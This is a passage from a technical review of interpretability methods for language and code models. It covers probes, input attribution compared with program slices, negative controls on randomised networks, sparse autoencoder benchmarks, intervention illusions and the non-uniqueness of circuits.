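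In CodeLlama, probes at the last token predicted whether an object was in the queried box with nearly 90% accuracy (chance is about 50%). Probes that predicted which box held each object stayed below 30% on the objects mentioned in the text (chance is about 12%). Probes also didn't find the box's earlier contents in earlier layers, where they would appear if the model applied the instructions one after another. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant objects in parallel once it reads the question. Linear probes could miss a table of box contents stored in some other form, but the small model trained on assignment chains also seemed to move only the values it needed.

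Tang and colleagues then studied how CodeLlama handles the removal of an object from a box. Probes could decode the removal at two places in the instruction, the object's name and the box number, and did better at the box number. Erasing the decoded information at the object's name made the model mention the object again, but erasing it at the box number had no effect, so the model didn't use the signal that probes decoded better.

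This means that the model marks the object as removed without recording which box it came from. In the original texts, each object appears in only one box, so this method always gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three new situations, and measured how often the models wrongly left the object out:

| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
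| The object is in a different box | The hat is in Box 3; remove the hat from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain the same object | Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill; remove the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The object returns | Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The predictions held for CodeLlama and partly for the larger Llama model, which almost never failed when an object returned. In the failed examples, Tang and colleagues erased the removal mark at the object's name, choosing the best layer for each situation. In CodeLlama, this corrected 66% of the failures in the first situation and 73% in the second. It corrected only 24% in the third, probably because that situation also requires the model to work out which instruction came last.

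## Input attribution compared with program dependencies

An interchange intervention requires a guess about where the model holds a variable. Input attribution doesn't, because it scores the tokens of the prompt, whereas edge attribution patching applies similar gradients to connections inside the model. To check the token scores, researchers can use an analyser to find the parts of a program that can affect its result, then count how many of them the attribution method highlights. This check is limited because attribution is supposed to find what the model's output depends on, which may not be the same parts of the program.

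### Slices and overlap scores

A program slice contains the statements that may affect a chosen value. This program reads one number and prints another:

```python
n = int(input())
m = 9
k = n * n
if n > 2: m = n + 1
print(m)
```

To slice the program for the printed value, an analyser starts at the last line and works backwards. The printed `m` may come from line 2 or line 4, and line 4 reads `n`, which comes from line 1. Nothing in this chain reads `k`, so the slice is lines 1, 2, 4 and 5. According to *SLICET5* (2025), conventional tools build a dependence graph by adding data-dependency edges to the program's syntax tree. Dynamic slicing executes the program and covers only that run. If the input is 4, line 4 overwrites the 9 from line 2, so the dynamic slice is only lines 1, 4 and 5.

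*Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) uses a different definition, which keeps the elements between the input and the output and adds the conditions that control whether they run. This definition would leave out line 2 here, because the 9 doesn't depend on the input.

The usual score for comparing a slice with a heat map is intersection over union:

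```
IoU = lines in both sets / lines in at least one set
```

Suppose an attribution method ranks lines 1, 3, 4 and 5 highest. Three of them are in the static slice, and the two sets together cover all five lines, so the IoU is 3/5 = 0.6. The IoU with the dynamic slice is 3/4 = 0.75, although the attributions haven't changed.

IoU is lower than the share of correct highlights. If a method highlights as many tokens as the label contains and a share *q* of them are correct, the IoU is *q*/(2 − *q*), so a method with half its highlights correct scores only 0.33. Random highlights score about 0.11 if the label covers a fifth of the program.

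### Vulnerability detectors and bug paths

Most comparisons of this kind use vulnerability detectors, which are models trained to classify a function as vulnerable or safe. In *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?*, Steenhoek, Sharmin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned four code models (CodeBERT, LineVul, UniXcoder and CodeT5) on C and C++ functions. They compared the models' most influential tokens with two labels. The first is the bug path, which is the sequence of statements that leads to the faulty condition, as reported by the static analyser Infer. The second is the potentially vulnerable statement, which is any operation of a kind that can go wrong, such as a memory allocation, an array access or an addition. For each program, they averaged the overlap across four attribution methods: two simple gradient methods, DeepLift, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values.

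The median IoU with the bug paths was 5% or lower for every model, which means roughly one highlighted token in ten was on the path. The median IoU with the potentially vulnerable statements was between 10% and 20%. Steenhoek and colleagues conclude that the models pay some attention to individual risky operations but have not learned to follow a bug from its origin to its effect.

These numbers are weak evidence for that conclusion. The higher overlap may be mostly chance, because potentially vulnerable statements include every addition and array access and so could easily cover a fifth of a function. The paper gives no score for random highlights. A function also has 5.29 overlapping bug paths on average, and each counts separately, so highlights that follow one path perfectly lose points on the others.

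The detectors in the bug-path test were also poor. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were between 57 and 68. About 53% of the functions in that dataset are vulnerable, so labeling every function vulnerable would score about 70 on a test set with the same mix. There is little reason to expect heat maps of detectors this weak to follow the bug path.

In a second experiment, Steenhoek and colleagues placed a copy of the potentially vulnerable statements in front of each function. This improved F1 in 11 of 16 combinations of model and dataset and raised the mean overlap by between 36% and 111%. However, they also counted highlights on the copied tokens as correct. This enlarged the set of correct tokens, so even random highlights would have scored better.

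Accurate detectors also get low overlap scores. In *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LineVul and CodeT5, which then classified functions with F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.93. The overlap between the lines that influenced the models and the vulnerable lines was only 0.08 to 0.12, whether influence was measured with attention weights, integrated gradients or a method that passes relevance backwards through the network. Pintore and colleagues conclude that lines unrelated to the vulnerability drive most of the predictions.

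The study's overlap measure makes high scores hard to reach, though. Each line has a relevance between 0 and 1 and a label of 1 if it is vulnerable or 0 if it is not. The measure takes the smaller and larger of these two values for each line, then divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. In one example, the single vulnerable line had a relevance of 0.35 and the other lines added up to 7.39, so the score was 0.35/8.39 = 0.04. If the vulnerable line had had a relevance of 1, the score would have been only 1/8.39 = 0.12. A method can therefore rank the right line first and score no better than the study's averages. Also, 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions were too long for the models, so some labelled lines may be in parts the models never saw.

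Newer language models can explain their verdicts in words, but Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, found that 30.3% of correct verdicts came with hallucinated or causally wrong reasoning. This finding also comes from comparing explanations with the program. A written explanation can misdescribe the bug, the model's own computation, or both.

### When a correct heat map gets a low score

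In the opening example, the call `f((3, 4, 2), 50)` adds up the items and ignores the argument `x`, so the slice for the result includes the values 3, 4 and 2 but not 50. If an attribution method ranks 3, 2 and 50 highest, its IoU with the slice is 2/4 = 0.5. The score is the same whether or not the model uses the argument, although highlighting the 50 is a mistake only if the model ignores it. A heat map of 3, 4 and 2 would score a perfect 1 in both cases, even though it would be wrong about a model that uses the argument.

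Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured both sides of this in *Beyond Fidelity* by testing ten attribution methods on seven older detectors, with random highlights as a baseline. They left out the dataset with Infer's bug paths because an earlier audit had found more than two-thirds of its labels inaccurate. The table shows results for TokenLSTM, a simple detector that reads a function token by token, on synthetic test programs. The middle column gives the average fall in the detector's vulnerability score when Cheng and colleagues altered the seven highest-ranked tokens. The last column gives the share of tokens in the lines changed by the bug's fix that are among those seven.

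| Method | Fall in vulnerability score | Coverage of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.57 | 23% |
| LIME | 0.65 | 17% |
| Gradient × input | 0.66 | 17% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.67 | 17% |
| DeepLift | 0.38 | 22% |
| Random tokens | 0.10 | 11% |
| Best possible coverage | – | 85% |

Layer-wise relevance propagation found tokens that strongly affected the detector, but few of them were part of the fix. DeepLift found more of the fix, but altering the tokens it chose affected the detector less than with any other method. A researcher who chose a method by its overlap with the fix would prefer DeepLift, even though it seems to describe the detector less well. The effects may be partly due to the altered programs being unusual, but altering random tokens had much less effect.

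Other evidence suggests that such vulnerability detectors rely on shortcuts. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, trained a classifier on 23 simple measurements of a function, such as its numbers of loops and local variables. Its F1 score was 20.3%, compared with 20.7% for the best of five fine-tuned code models. They then applied real edits from each function's history. Changes in the measurements explained 42% of the variation in UniXcoder's prediction shifts and 25% in LineVul's, but almost none in those of two models with about 7 billion parameters.

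A real edit changes many things at once, so this doesn't prove that the models count variables. If a model does rely on such a count, an accurate heat map would spread over every declaration in the function rather than highlight a small group of tokens.

Sometimes the model's input doesn't contain the cause of the bug. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) compared six attribution methods on the vulnerability detector VulDeePecker and three malware detectors. In one program, a call to `memmove` copies 100 characters into a buffer with room for 50. A preprocessing step replaces both buffer sizes with the same placeholder before the code reaches VulDeePecker. The detector flags the program, but it cannot have compared the sizes, so any heat map that seems to show this comparison is misleading.

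The attribution methods also make mistakes, since their results contradict each other. On this program, integrated gradients highlighted a harmless call that fills the other buffer. LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions for altered inputs, highlighted `memmove` and scored the harmless call as evidence against a vulnerability. LIME would therefore score better against a label based on the bug. But when Warnecke and colleagues removed the highest-ranked tokens across the whole dataset, the two methods did about equally well. LIME's results also varied between runs. Two runs on the same VulDeePecker input shared on average fewer than half of their ten highest-ranked tokens.

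### Fragments that fix a prediction

Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by deriving the right answer from the model's behaviour. *WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) looks for the smallest fragment of a program such that the model makes the same prediction from the fragment alone, but a different one when the fragment is deleted from the full program.

The main example is a Java method that adds an entry to a list. A model correctly names the method `addItem`. The method also contains the statement `log("Add item;")`. The model still predicts `addItem` when given only that statement, but deleting it from the full method hardly affects the prediction, so the statement is sufficient but not necessary. The expression `mItems.add()` is both sufficient and necessary.

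The search tries single statements first, then pairs, then groups of three. In more than a million programs, it never needed more than three statements. It then deletes tokens from the fragment, or replaces them with words the model has never seen, as long as both conditions still hold. The final fragments averaged about 6 to 10 tokens across four models, which predict method names, describe code or find misused variables. For one bubble sort, the single word `swapped` was enough for the model to predict the name `sort`. A slice for the sorted array would include the loop, the comparison and the assignments, so a heat map that correctly highlighted `swapped` would overlap with it very little.

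Wang and colleagues then checked how often the highest-ranked tokens of three attribution methods contained the whole fragment. These are the results for CodeBERT:

| Tokens included | Integrated gradients | SHAP | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 6% | 6% | 42% |
| Top 50% | 13% | 16% | 52% |
| Top 90% | 30% | 74% | 63% |

The last row is the strangest because integrated gradients did worse than a random ranking. CodeBERT's fragments have about seven tokens, and a random ranking would put all seven in the top 90% about half of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Integrated gradients did so in only 30% of programs. In the other 70%, it ranked at least one token that the prediction needs in the bottom 10%. This may be because the ranking puts tokens with large negative scores last, even though they have large effects.

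The test is strict because missing one token of the fragment counts as a complete failure. Attribution also has a different aim. A high integrated gradients score would be correct for a token that raises the probability of a prediction, even if the token isn't necessary for it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria differ fundamentally from those of the attribution methods.

WheaCha also assumes that a model treats a bare fragment like `mItems.add();` much as it treats a whole method, although the model saw only whole methods in training. To test this, Wang and colleagues generated fragments from the training programs, had students and professional developers check whether each one fitted its label, and added about 1.76 million of them to the training data of four datasets. After retraining, WheaCha identified exactly the same fragment as before in 92.5% to 97.3% of test programs,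 compared with 38% to 46% for an earlier method that only requires the fragment to be sufficient.

This is good evidence that the fragments are not an artefact of unfamiliar input. But the added examples trained the models to predict a label from fragments that WheaCha had produced, so part of the agreement may come from the retraining.

### Features that researchers plant

A researcher can also decide in advance what the model has to use. She could label a collection of functions by coin toss and insert the line `int k7 = 0;` into every function labelled positive, so that nothing else in the functions predicts the label. If a model trained on them classifies new examples correctly, it must be using the inserted line. The researcher then knows which line an attribution method should highlight, which she could not learn from a comparison with a randomised network.

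*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) modifies datasets so that the correct attributions are known. It reports deficiencies in all three kinds of explanation tested: gradient-based saliency maps, attention weights and rationales (short extracts that a model selects as the basis for its prediction). *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) trains models for which the relative importance of features is known, and finds that some methods are more likely than others to highlight unimportant features.

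*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) used partly synthetic text in which particular words give away the label. Attribution methods sometimes found these words better with settings that earlier work had dismissed as inferior than with the recommended settings. A poor result may therefore come from the settings rather than the method.

A planted feature provides a known answer only if the original data contain no other clue. If a researcher inserts two tokens together, the model may use only one, and she won't know which. Planted features are also usually much simpler than program dependencies. A method that reliably finds one conspicuous word may still fail when the output depends on a combination of three ordinary statements. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses fully synthetic test settings and acknowledges that they may look primitive compared with real datasets and the networks trained on them.

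Cheng and colleagues ran a less artificial version on code. They collected pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions with the same number of lines, so the repaired lines were nearly the only difference, and retrained four detectors on them. They compared the highlights for three of these detectors before and after retraining. The highlights moved towards the repaired lines, as expected if the low coverage had come partly from the models. For TokenLSTM, the coverage of SHAP's top seven tokens rose from 21% to 34%. For the graph-based detector Reveal, coverage by the method Grad-CAM rose from 40% to 68%.

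However, DeepLift's coverage decreased for another detector, IVDetect. For Reveal, masking the repaired lines lowered the vulnerability score by 0.15 after retraining, slightly less than the 0.18 before. The attribution scores suggest that Reveal relied more on those lines after retraining, but the masking results don't support this.

### Edits that change a dependency

A third design changes what the program does while keeping its text almost the same. In Cheng and colleagues' synthetic programs, a typical bug looks like this in simplified form:

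```cpp
char *data = new char[50];
char dest[100];
memmove(dest, data, 100);
```

The last line reads 100 bytes from a 50-byte buffer. In the dataset, the repaired version enlarges `data` to 100. Cheng and colleagues took 100 correctly detected programs from each of six groups and repaired them in other ways, such as by copying only 50 bytes. The detectors classified 10% to 32% of these new repairs as safe, a rate 55 to 87 percentage points lower than for the dataset's own repairs.

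The detectors had apparently learned to recognise the usual repair rather than the overflow. A heat map of the original program that highlighted the length in the last line would overlap well with the bug, but the highlight would probably be a false positive if changing that length to 50 left the detector's score the same. Cheng and colleagues report only the verdicts, so the score may have shifted by too little to change the verdict.

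The same design works for the argument `x`. Changing one letter in the loop header of `f`, from `for x in items` to `for y in items`, stops the loop from overwriting the argument, so `f((3, 4, 2), 50)` adds 50 three times and returns 150 instead of 9. Suppose a model answers both versions correctly, and replacing 50 with 60 changes only its answer for the edited program, to 180. The 50 then affects the model's answer after the edit but apparently not before it. An attribution method should score the 50 much higher in the edited program, and a method that scores it equally in both has failed. A model may be less likely to answer the edited program correctly, as the comparison requires, because programmers rarely write a loop that doesn't use its own variable.

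## False positives and explanations that are not unique

Researchers can also test an interpretability method on a network with nothing to find. Any explanation the method returns is then a false positive.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had deliberately tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The paper averages the activations over each of 300 film-review sentences, then correlates each layer's main directions of variation with whether the sentence is positive. Some correlations pass the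 usual 5% threshold, as about one in twenty should by chance. A simple probe also predicts the sentiment better than guessing.

A standard statistical correction should remove the correlations. The probe is harder to dismiss, because a random network still turns different words into different vectors. A review containing "terrible" has a different average vector from one containing "wonderful", and a probe can learn the difference. Similarly, given the code `m = 417`, even a probe trained on a randomised CodeLlama could probably infer the type of `m` from the digits.

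The fair comparison is therefore with random networks, not with guessing. The paper trains the same probe on *B* randomised copies of the model and computes

```
p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real model)
    / (B + 1)
```

With 100 copies, the smallest possible *p* is just under 1%, and 20 copies are enough to get below 5%.

The probing results are much weaker by this test. Every layer of the real BERT predicts sentiment far better than guessing, but no layer is statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers are distinguishable from them. The third test uses a probe to predict the location of a named place from the small model Pythia-160m, and randomises everything except the token embeddings. The embeddings alone explain about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduce this to about 38%, while the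 trained layers raise it slightly, which puts them clearly ahead of the random ones.

These results show that a probe's margin over guessing is poor evidence that the model has learned to compute anything. As the paper points out, much of the information about sentiment and parts of speech is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. The results don't show that most of BERT's layers lack this information.

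Randomising a single block tests whether that block matters, and a partly trained model shows when the result appeared during training. The paper also suggests randomly rotating the activations, but a linear probe can undo a rotation, so this control is useful only for claims about individual neurons.

Like probes, other interpretability methods can find apparent structure in random networks. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that saliency maps, a form of input attribution often used on images, can still look plausible after the weights have been randomised. Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders extract apparently interpretable features from random transformers. In both cases, the random network partly preserves structure that is already in the input.

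A negative control can also randomise the labels. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, predicted the properties that people associate with words from BERT's embeddings. On one dataset the score was 0.25, compared with 0.10 after they shuffled the properties and 0.01 when they used noise. They describe the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the originals, but these figures don't support that. Replacing only the correct categories with random ones lowered the score from 0.25 to 0.23. This small drop is weak evidence against the method, because categories are probably a small share of the dataset's 2,526 properties.

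### Planted features and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reconstruct each activation from a few learned directions, called features. Researchers hope these directions match the ones the model uses, but they can't check this for a real model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a combination of about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time.

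| SAE | Features recovered, all equally common | Features recovered, some much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7% to 9% |

The three SAEs that failed still reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining about 67% of the variance in the first setting and 71% in the second. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 equally common features. A feature counted as recovered if an SAE direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When the frequencies varied, all four SAEs found almost only the most common features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because it strictly limits the number of active features, which leaves less room for other solutions.

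Good reconstruction is weak evidence here that an SAE has found the correct features, as a rough calculation shows. In 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions to a given vector typically has a cosine of about a third with it, so it accounts for about a tenth of the vector's squared length. An SAE that could pick 20 of these directions one after another, each the closest to what remained of the vector, could reconstruct most of it without a single correct feature.

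The crowding also makes this test unusually hard. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, where a feature's nearest neighbour has an average cosine of only about 0.15. They also made their features more realistic by having some tend to occur together and some occur only when a more general feature does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Their SAEs have room for 4,096 features.

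In this test, Matryoshka SAEs matched the planted features best, despite poor reconstruction and their failure in the other test. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which do pick directions one after another, reconstructed best but matched the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed better but recovered the features less well, much as the rough calculation would suggest. Even the best SAE reached an F1 score of only about 0.88 at detecting when its features were active, compared with 0.97 for ordinary probes trained with the correct labels.

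### Which SAE scores track recovery?

Researchers also judge SAEs on real models by how useful or understandable their features are. Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of SAEs at random values to test whether scores on these measures depend on learning the right features. On Gemma-2-2B, the frozen SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's knowledge.

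However, one of the frozen versions still lets each direction move, as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. Within that limit, a direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature perpendicular to its starting direction, which may be enough to detect the feature. Another version freezes only the directions, so the SAE can still learn when each feature should be active. Good scores for these versions are a reason for caution about the benchmarks, but they don't show that the trained SAEs learned nothing.

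In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the planted features of SynthSAEBench and correlated three benchmark scores with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true ones. Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can detect a concept from only a few SAE features. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features tied to one concept and checks whether probes for related concepts still work. Spurious correlation removal tests whether a probe that has confused two concepts can be corrected by removing the features of the unwanted one.

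| Score | Few features used | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single planted features (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of planted features (1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracks recovery reasonably well, but targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal are unreliable. At its standard setting of 10 features, targeted probe perturbation is unrelated to recovery. Spurious correlation removal looks acceptable at that setting, but it ranks a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features, better SAEs tend to get worse scores. On Gemma, both scores fell during training at the 500-feature setting.

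Sparse probing accuracy has a ceiling, so it cannot always distinguish better SAEs from worse ones. When probes used 16 features, nearly all the SAEs detected single planted features with over 99% accuracy, although their average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The artificial data contain no text and no language model, so Chanin could not use them to test the scores for interpretability and for editing a model's knowledge.

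### How a probe comes to rely on unused directions

A probe can fail in a similar way, by predicting well from directions that the model ignores. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens with ordinary linear regression. Take one of the principal directions of the activations, along which variation is uncorrelated with variation along the others. Let *z_j* be the activation's value along it for example *j*, and *f_j* the value to be predicted, both with their averages subtracted. Because the directions are uncorrelated, the regression can choose the weight *w* for each of them separately, by minimising

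```
sum over j of (w·z_j − f_j)²  +  λw²
```

The second term penalises large weights. It is zero in unregularised regression, and with λ above zero the method is called ridge regression. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives

```
w · (sum of z_j² + λ) = sum of z_j·f_j
```

and dividing both sums by the number of examples *n* gives

```
w = cov / (variance + λ/n)
```

where *cov* is the covariance of *z* and *f*. Without the penalty, a direction that hardly varies gets a huge weight if it has even a little covariance with the target. Suppose the model uses a direction with variance 4 and covariance 2, and ignores one with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. The unregularised weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the ignored direction. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become about 0.49 and 0.01.

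Some covariance is nearly always present, because sampling noise alone produces a typical covariance of *σ_z σ_f / √n*, where *σ_z* and *σ_f* are the standard deviations of *z* and *f*, and *n* is the number of samples. Dividing by the variance *σ_z²* gives a weight of about *σ_f / (σ_z √n)*, which grows without limit as the standard deviation along the direction, *σ_z*, approaches zero.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on two models. One is a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each state, so the right output after any change to those probabilities is known exactly. The other is Llama-2-7B, from which they decoded people's birth years. On each model they compared an unregularised probe, a ridge probe and DAS, which searches for directions along which swapping activations has the intended effect.

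| Model | Method | Decoding error | Intervention loss | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state | Unregularised | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Three-state | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Three-state | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Unregularised | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

The unregularised probes decode best but are almost useless for changing the output. On Llama, their intervention loss is the same as with no intervention. Emneby and colleagues also searched the 100 directions with the largest weights in the Llama probe for a combination that affected the output, and found none.

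Testing a probe on new data, the usual safeguard, would have revealed the problem in only one of the two models. On Llama, the unregularised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new examples, while the ridge probe's error hardly changed. On the three-state model, the unregularised probe was still about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe on held-out sequences.

But the three-state result may be partly a numerical artifact. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ holds 91.5% of that probe's squared weight. A variance that small is probably rounding error, perhaps because the normalisation step at that point in the network keeps the activation constant along one direction. Many regression programs would discard such a direction automatically. The Llama result is more realistic, although held-out data would have exposed the problem there.

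Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing λ by how well interventions work. They chose their ridge probes that way, so the low intervention losses are partly expected. But all the candidates were fitted only for decoding, so it is notable that one came so close to DAS. The derivation covers regression on continuous values, whereas most of the probes on code are classifiers, and nobody has yet worked out how far the argument applies to them.

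### Swaps that activate an unused pathway

Interventions can also give false positives. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described an illusion in which a swap pushes activations to values that never occur naturally, and the output changes through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. A network with three hidden units is enough to show it. The network reads a number *x* and returns it:

```
h₁ = x        h₂ = 0        h₃ = x
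output = 2h₂ + h₃
```

The output doesn't use *h₁*, and *h₂* is always 0, so the answer comes from *h₃*. With 3 as the base input and 5 as the source, the activations are (3, 0, 3) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the component along the direction that combines *h₁* and *h₂* equally adds 1 to both. The base activation becomes (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2 + 3 = 5, the same as if the swap had changed *x* from 3 to 5.

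This works for every pair of inputs, so DAS could select this direction with 100% accuracy. But the swap doesn't change *h₃*, the only unit that affects the output in a normal run. It gets the value of *x* from *h₁* and changes the output through *h₂*, which normally has no effect.

Emneby and colleagues tried to limit this risk on Llama by copying only values that the source input produces. This doesn't fully remove the risk, because in the example the value along the chosen direction also comes from the source, and only its combination with the rest of the activation is unnatural. Their ridge probes protect against it better. Since *h₂* never varies, it has no covariance with anything, and ridge regression gives it a weight of zero. The ridge probe would combine *h₁* and *h₃* instead, and swapping along that direction gives (5, 0, 5), the source's own activation. The fairly close agreement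 between ridge and DAS is therefore some evidence that their DAS directions are not illusions of this kind.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and other developers of DAS argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion can also include intuitive, desirable explanations, and that the practical examples resulted from how those subspaces had been trained and evaluated. The small network shows why a definition is hard to get right. The direction through *h₁* and *h₃* also includes a unit whose output nothing uses, yet swapping along that direction is harmless.

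### Alignments that compute the answer themselves

DAS looks only for linear subspaces, but a model might store a variable in a more complicated way. A method could search more broadly by allowing any reversible translation between the activations and the program's variables. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts a 2025 result from Sutter and colleagues showing that such methods can find explanations even for random networks.

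A sufficiently flexible translation can compute the program itself, so the swaps can succeed even if the network does not run the program. If every input produces a different activation, the translation can identify both inputs, compute the program's answer after the swap, and return an activation that the network happens to turn into that answer. The network only needs to be able to produce each answer. A powerful probe that learns the task from its training labels has the same flaw, which interventions were supposed to fix.

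Restricting the search to linear subspaces reduces the problem but may miss variables that the model uses. Researchers who want a more flexible search could also run it on randomised copies of the model as a control. The non-linear projections that improved scores on MIB would be good candidates for this control, because a gain that also appeared on randomised copies would be weak evidence about the trained model.

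### One function, several programs

Even a perfect fit may not single out one explanation. These two functions take bits, and `^` returns 1 if its two inputs differ:

```python
def direct(a, b):
    return b

def roundabout(a, b):
    c = a ^ b
    return a ^ c
```

The candidate explanations give the same result for all four possible inputs, so testing the outputs cannot show which one a network computes. An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence is compatible with only one candidate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two ways identifiability fails: underspecification, where the evidence is insufficient to choose between the candidates, and overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient on its own.

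An intervention can sometimes resolve the first problem. If some activation holds `c`, swapping it should change the answer under the second program, while the first program has no such variable. The second problem is more awkward. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example that, slightly simplified, has five components:

```
v₁ = b      v₂ = a      v₃ = a      v₄ = a ^ b      v₅ = a ^ b
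output = v₁ ^ v₂ ^ v₃ ^ v₄ ^ v₅
```

The second and third components cancel out, as do the fourth and fifth, so the output is *b*. With everything else set to zero, *v₁* alone gives the right answer, and so do *v₂* and *v₄* together. The first circuit is the direct program and the second is the roundabout one. They share no components, and neither contains an unnecessary one. A method that starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, as ACDC does, would keep all five, because removing any one of them changes the output.

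Replacing the outside components with values from another input instead of zeros doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because those values also cancel, but swapping one component at a time does. If *v₁* were the whole mechanism, changing *v₂* would have no effect, but it flips the answer. The same test rules out each of the other components as the whole mechanism, so only the description with all five components predicts every swap.

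*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves a similar result for a network in which two units, *A* and *B*, copy the input and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting *A* to zero never changes the output, because *B* still copies the input. But when the input is 0, replacing *A*'s value with its value from an input of 1 changes the output to 1. The circuit with only *B* fails to predict this, and the circuit with only *A* fails in the same way when *B*'s value is replaced, so only the circuit with both units predicts both results. Preferring smaller circuits would not have helped, because *A* and *B* are interchangeable. More generally, the paper proves that if some explanation fits exactly, adding interventions cannot increase the number that do.

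### Many circuits for one behaviour

Real language models seem to have the same problem. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the right name. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. Each circuit chooses the right name 100% of the time with everything else set to zero.

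Chen and colleagues call this overlap close to chance. It is about twice the roughly 46 edges that two random circuits of these sizes would share, though still very small. They found similar pairs for the other tasks they tried, including Python docstring completion, where the overlap was 11%. For the name task, 20 circuits had only 11 edges in common.

However, a circuit made of only those 11 edges still picks the right name over 90% of the time, and one made of just three of them does so 86.7% of the time. When Chen and colleagues removed those three edges from circuits already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, about the same as guessing. When they instead banned the three from the start, the search found no circuit for the full task with an accuracy above 80%. They argue that even these edges are not essential, because the search succeeds without them if the sentences are split into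 two groups by the order of the names, and because removing any one of them from the full model has almost no effect. The second point is puzzling because the three edges form a single path, so removing one should interrupt it, but accuracy stays above 99% until a second edge is removed and then falls to about 31%.

The search itself may also produce some of the variety. Chen and colleagues mostly set the edges outside the circuit to zero, which made faithfulness scores unreliable in Geng and colleagues' comparisons. They also use a lenient test, counting a circuit as correct whenever it prefers the right name to the wrong one. And pruning can assemble a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have, as Drori showed with his absurd pronoun task. Chen and colleagues' results are strong evidence that this kind of search doesn't have a unique answer, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 normally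 uses dozens of separate mechanisms to choose a name.

### Asking for more

Stricter requirements do make the circuits agree more. Chen and colleagues repeated the search with another method, Edge Pruning, using two training objectives. One only rewards the right answer, and the other requires the circuit to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. The table shows the overlap between the two least similar circuits from different random starts:

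| Task | Right answer only | All of the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the name | 6% | 34% |
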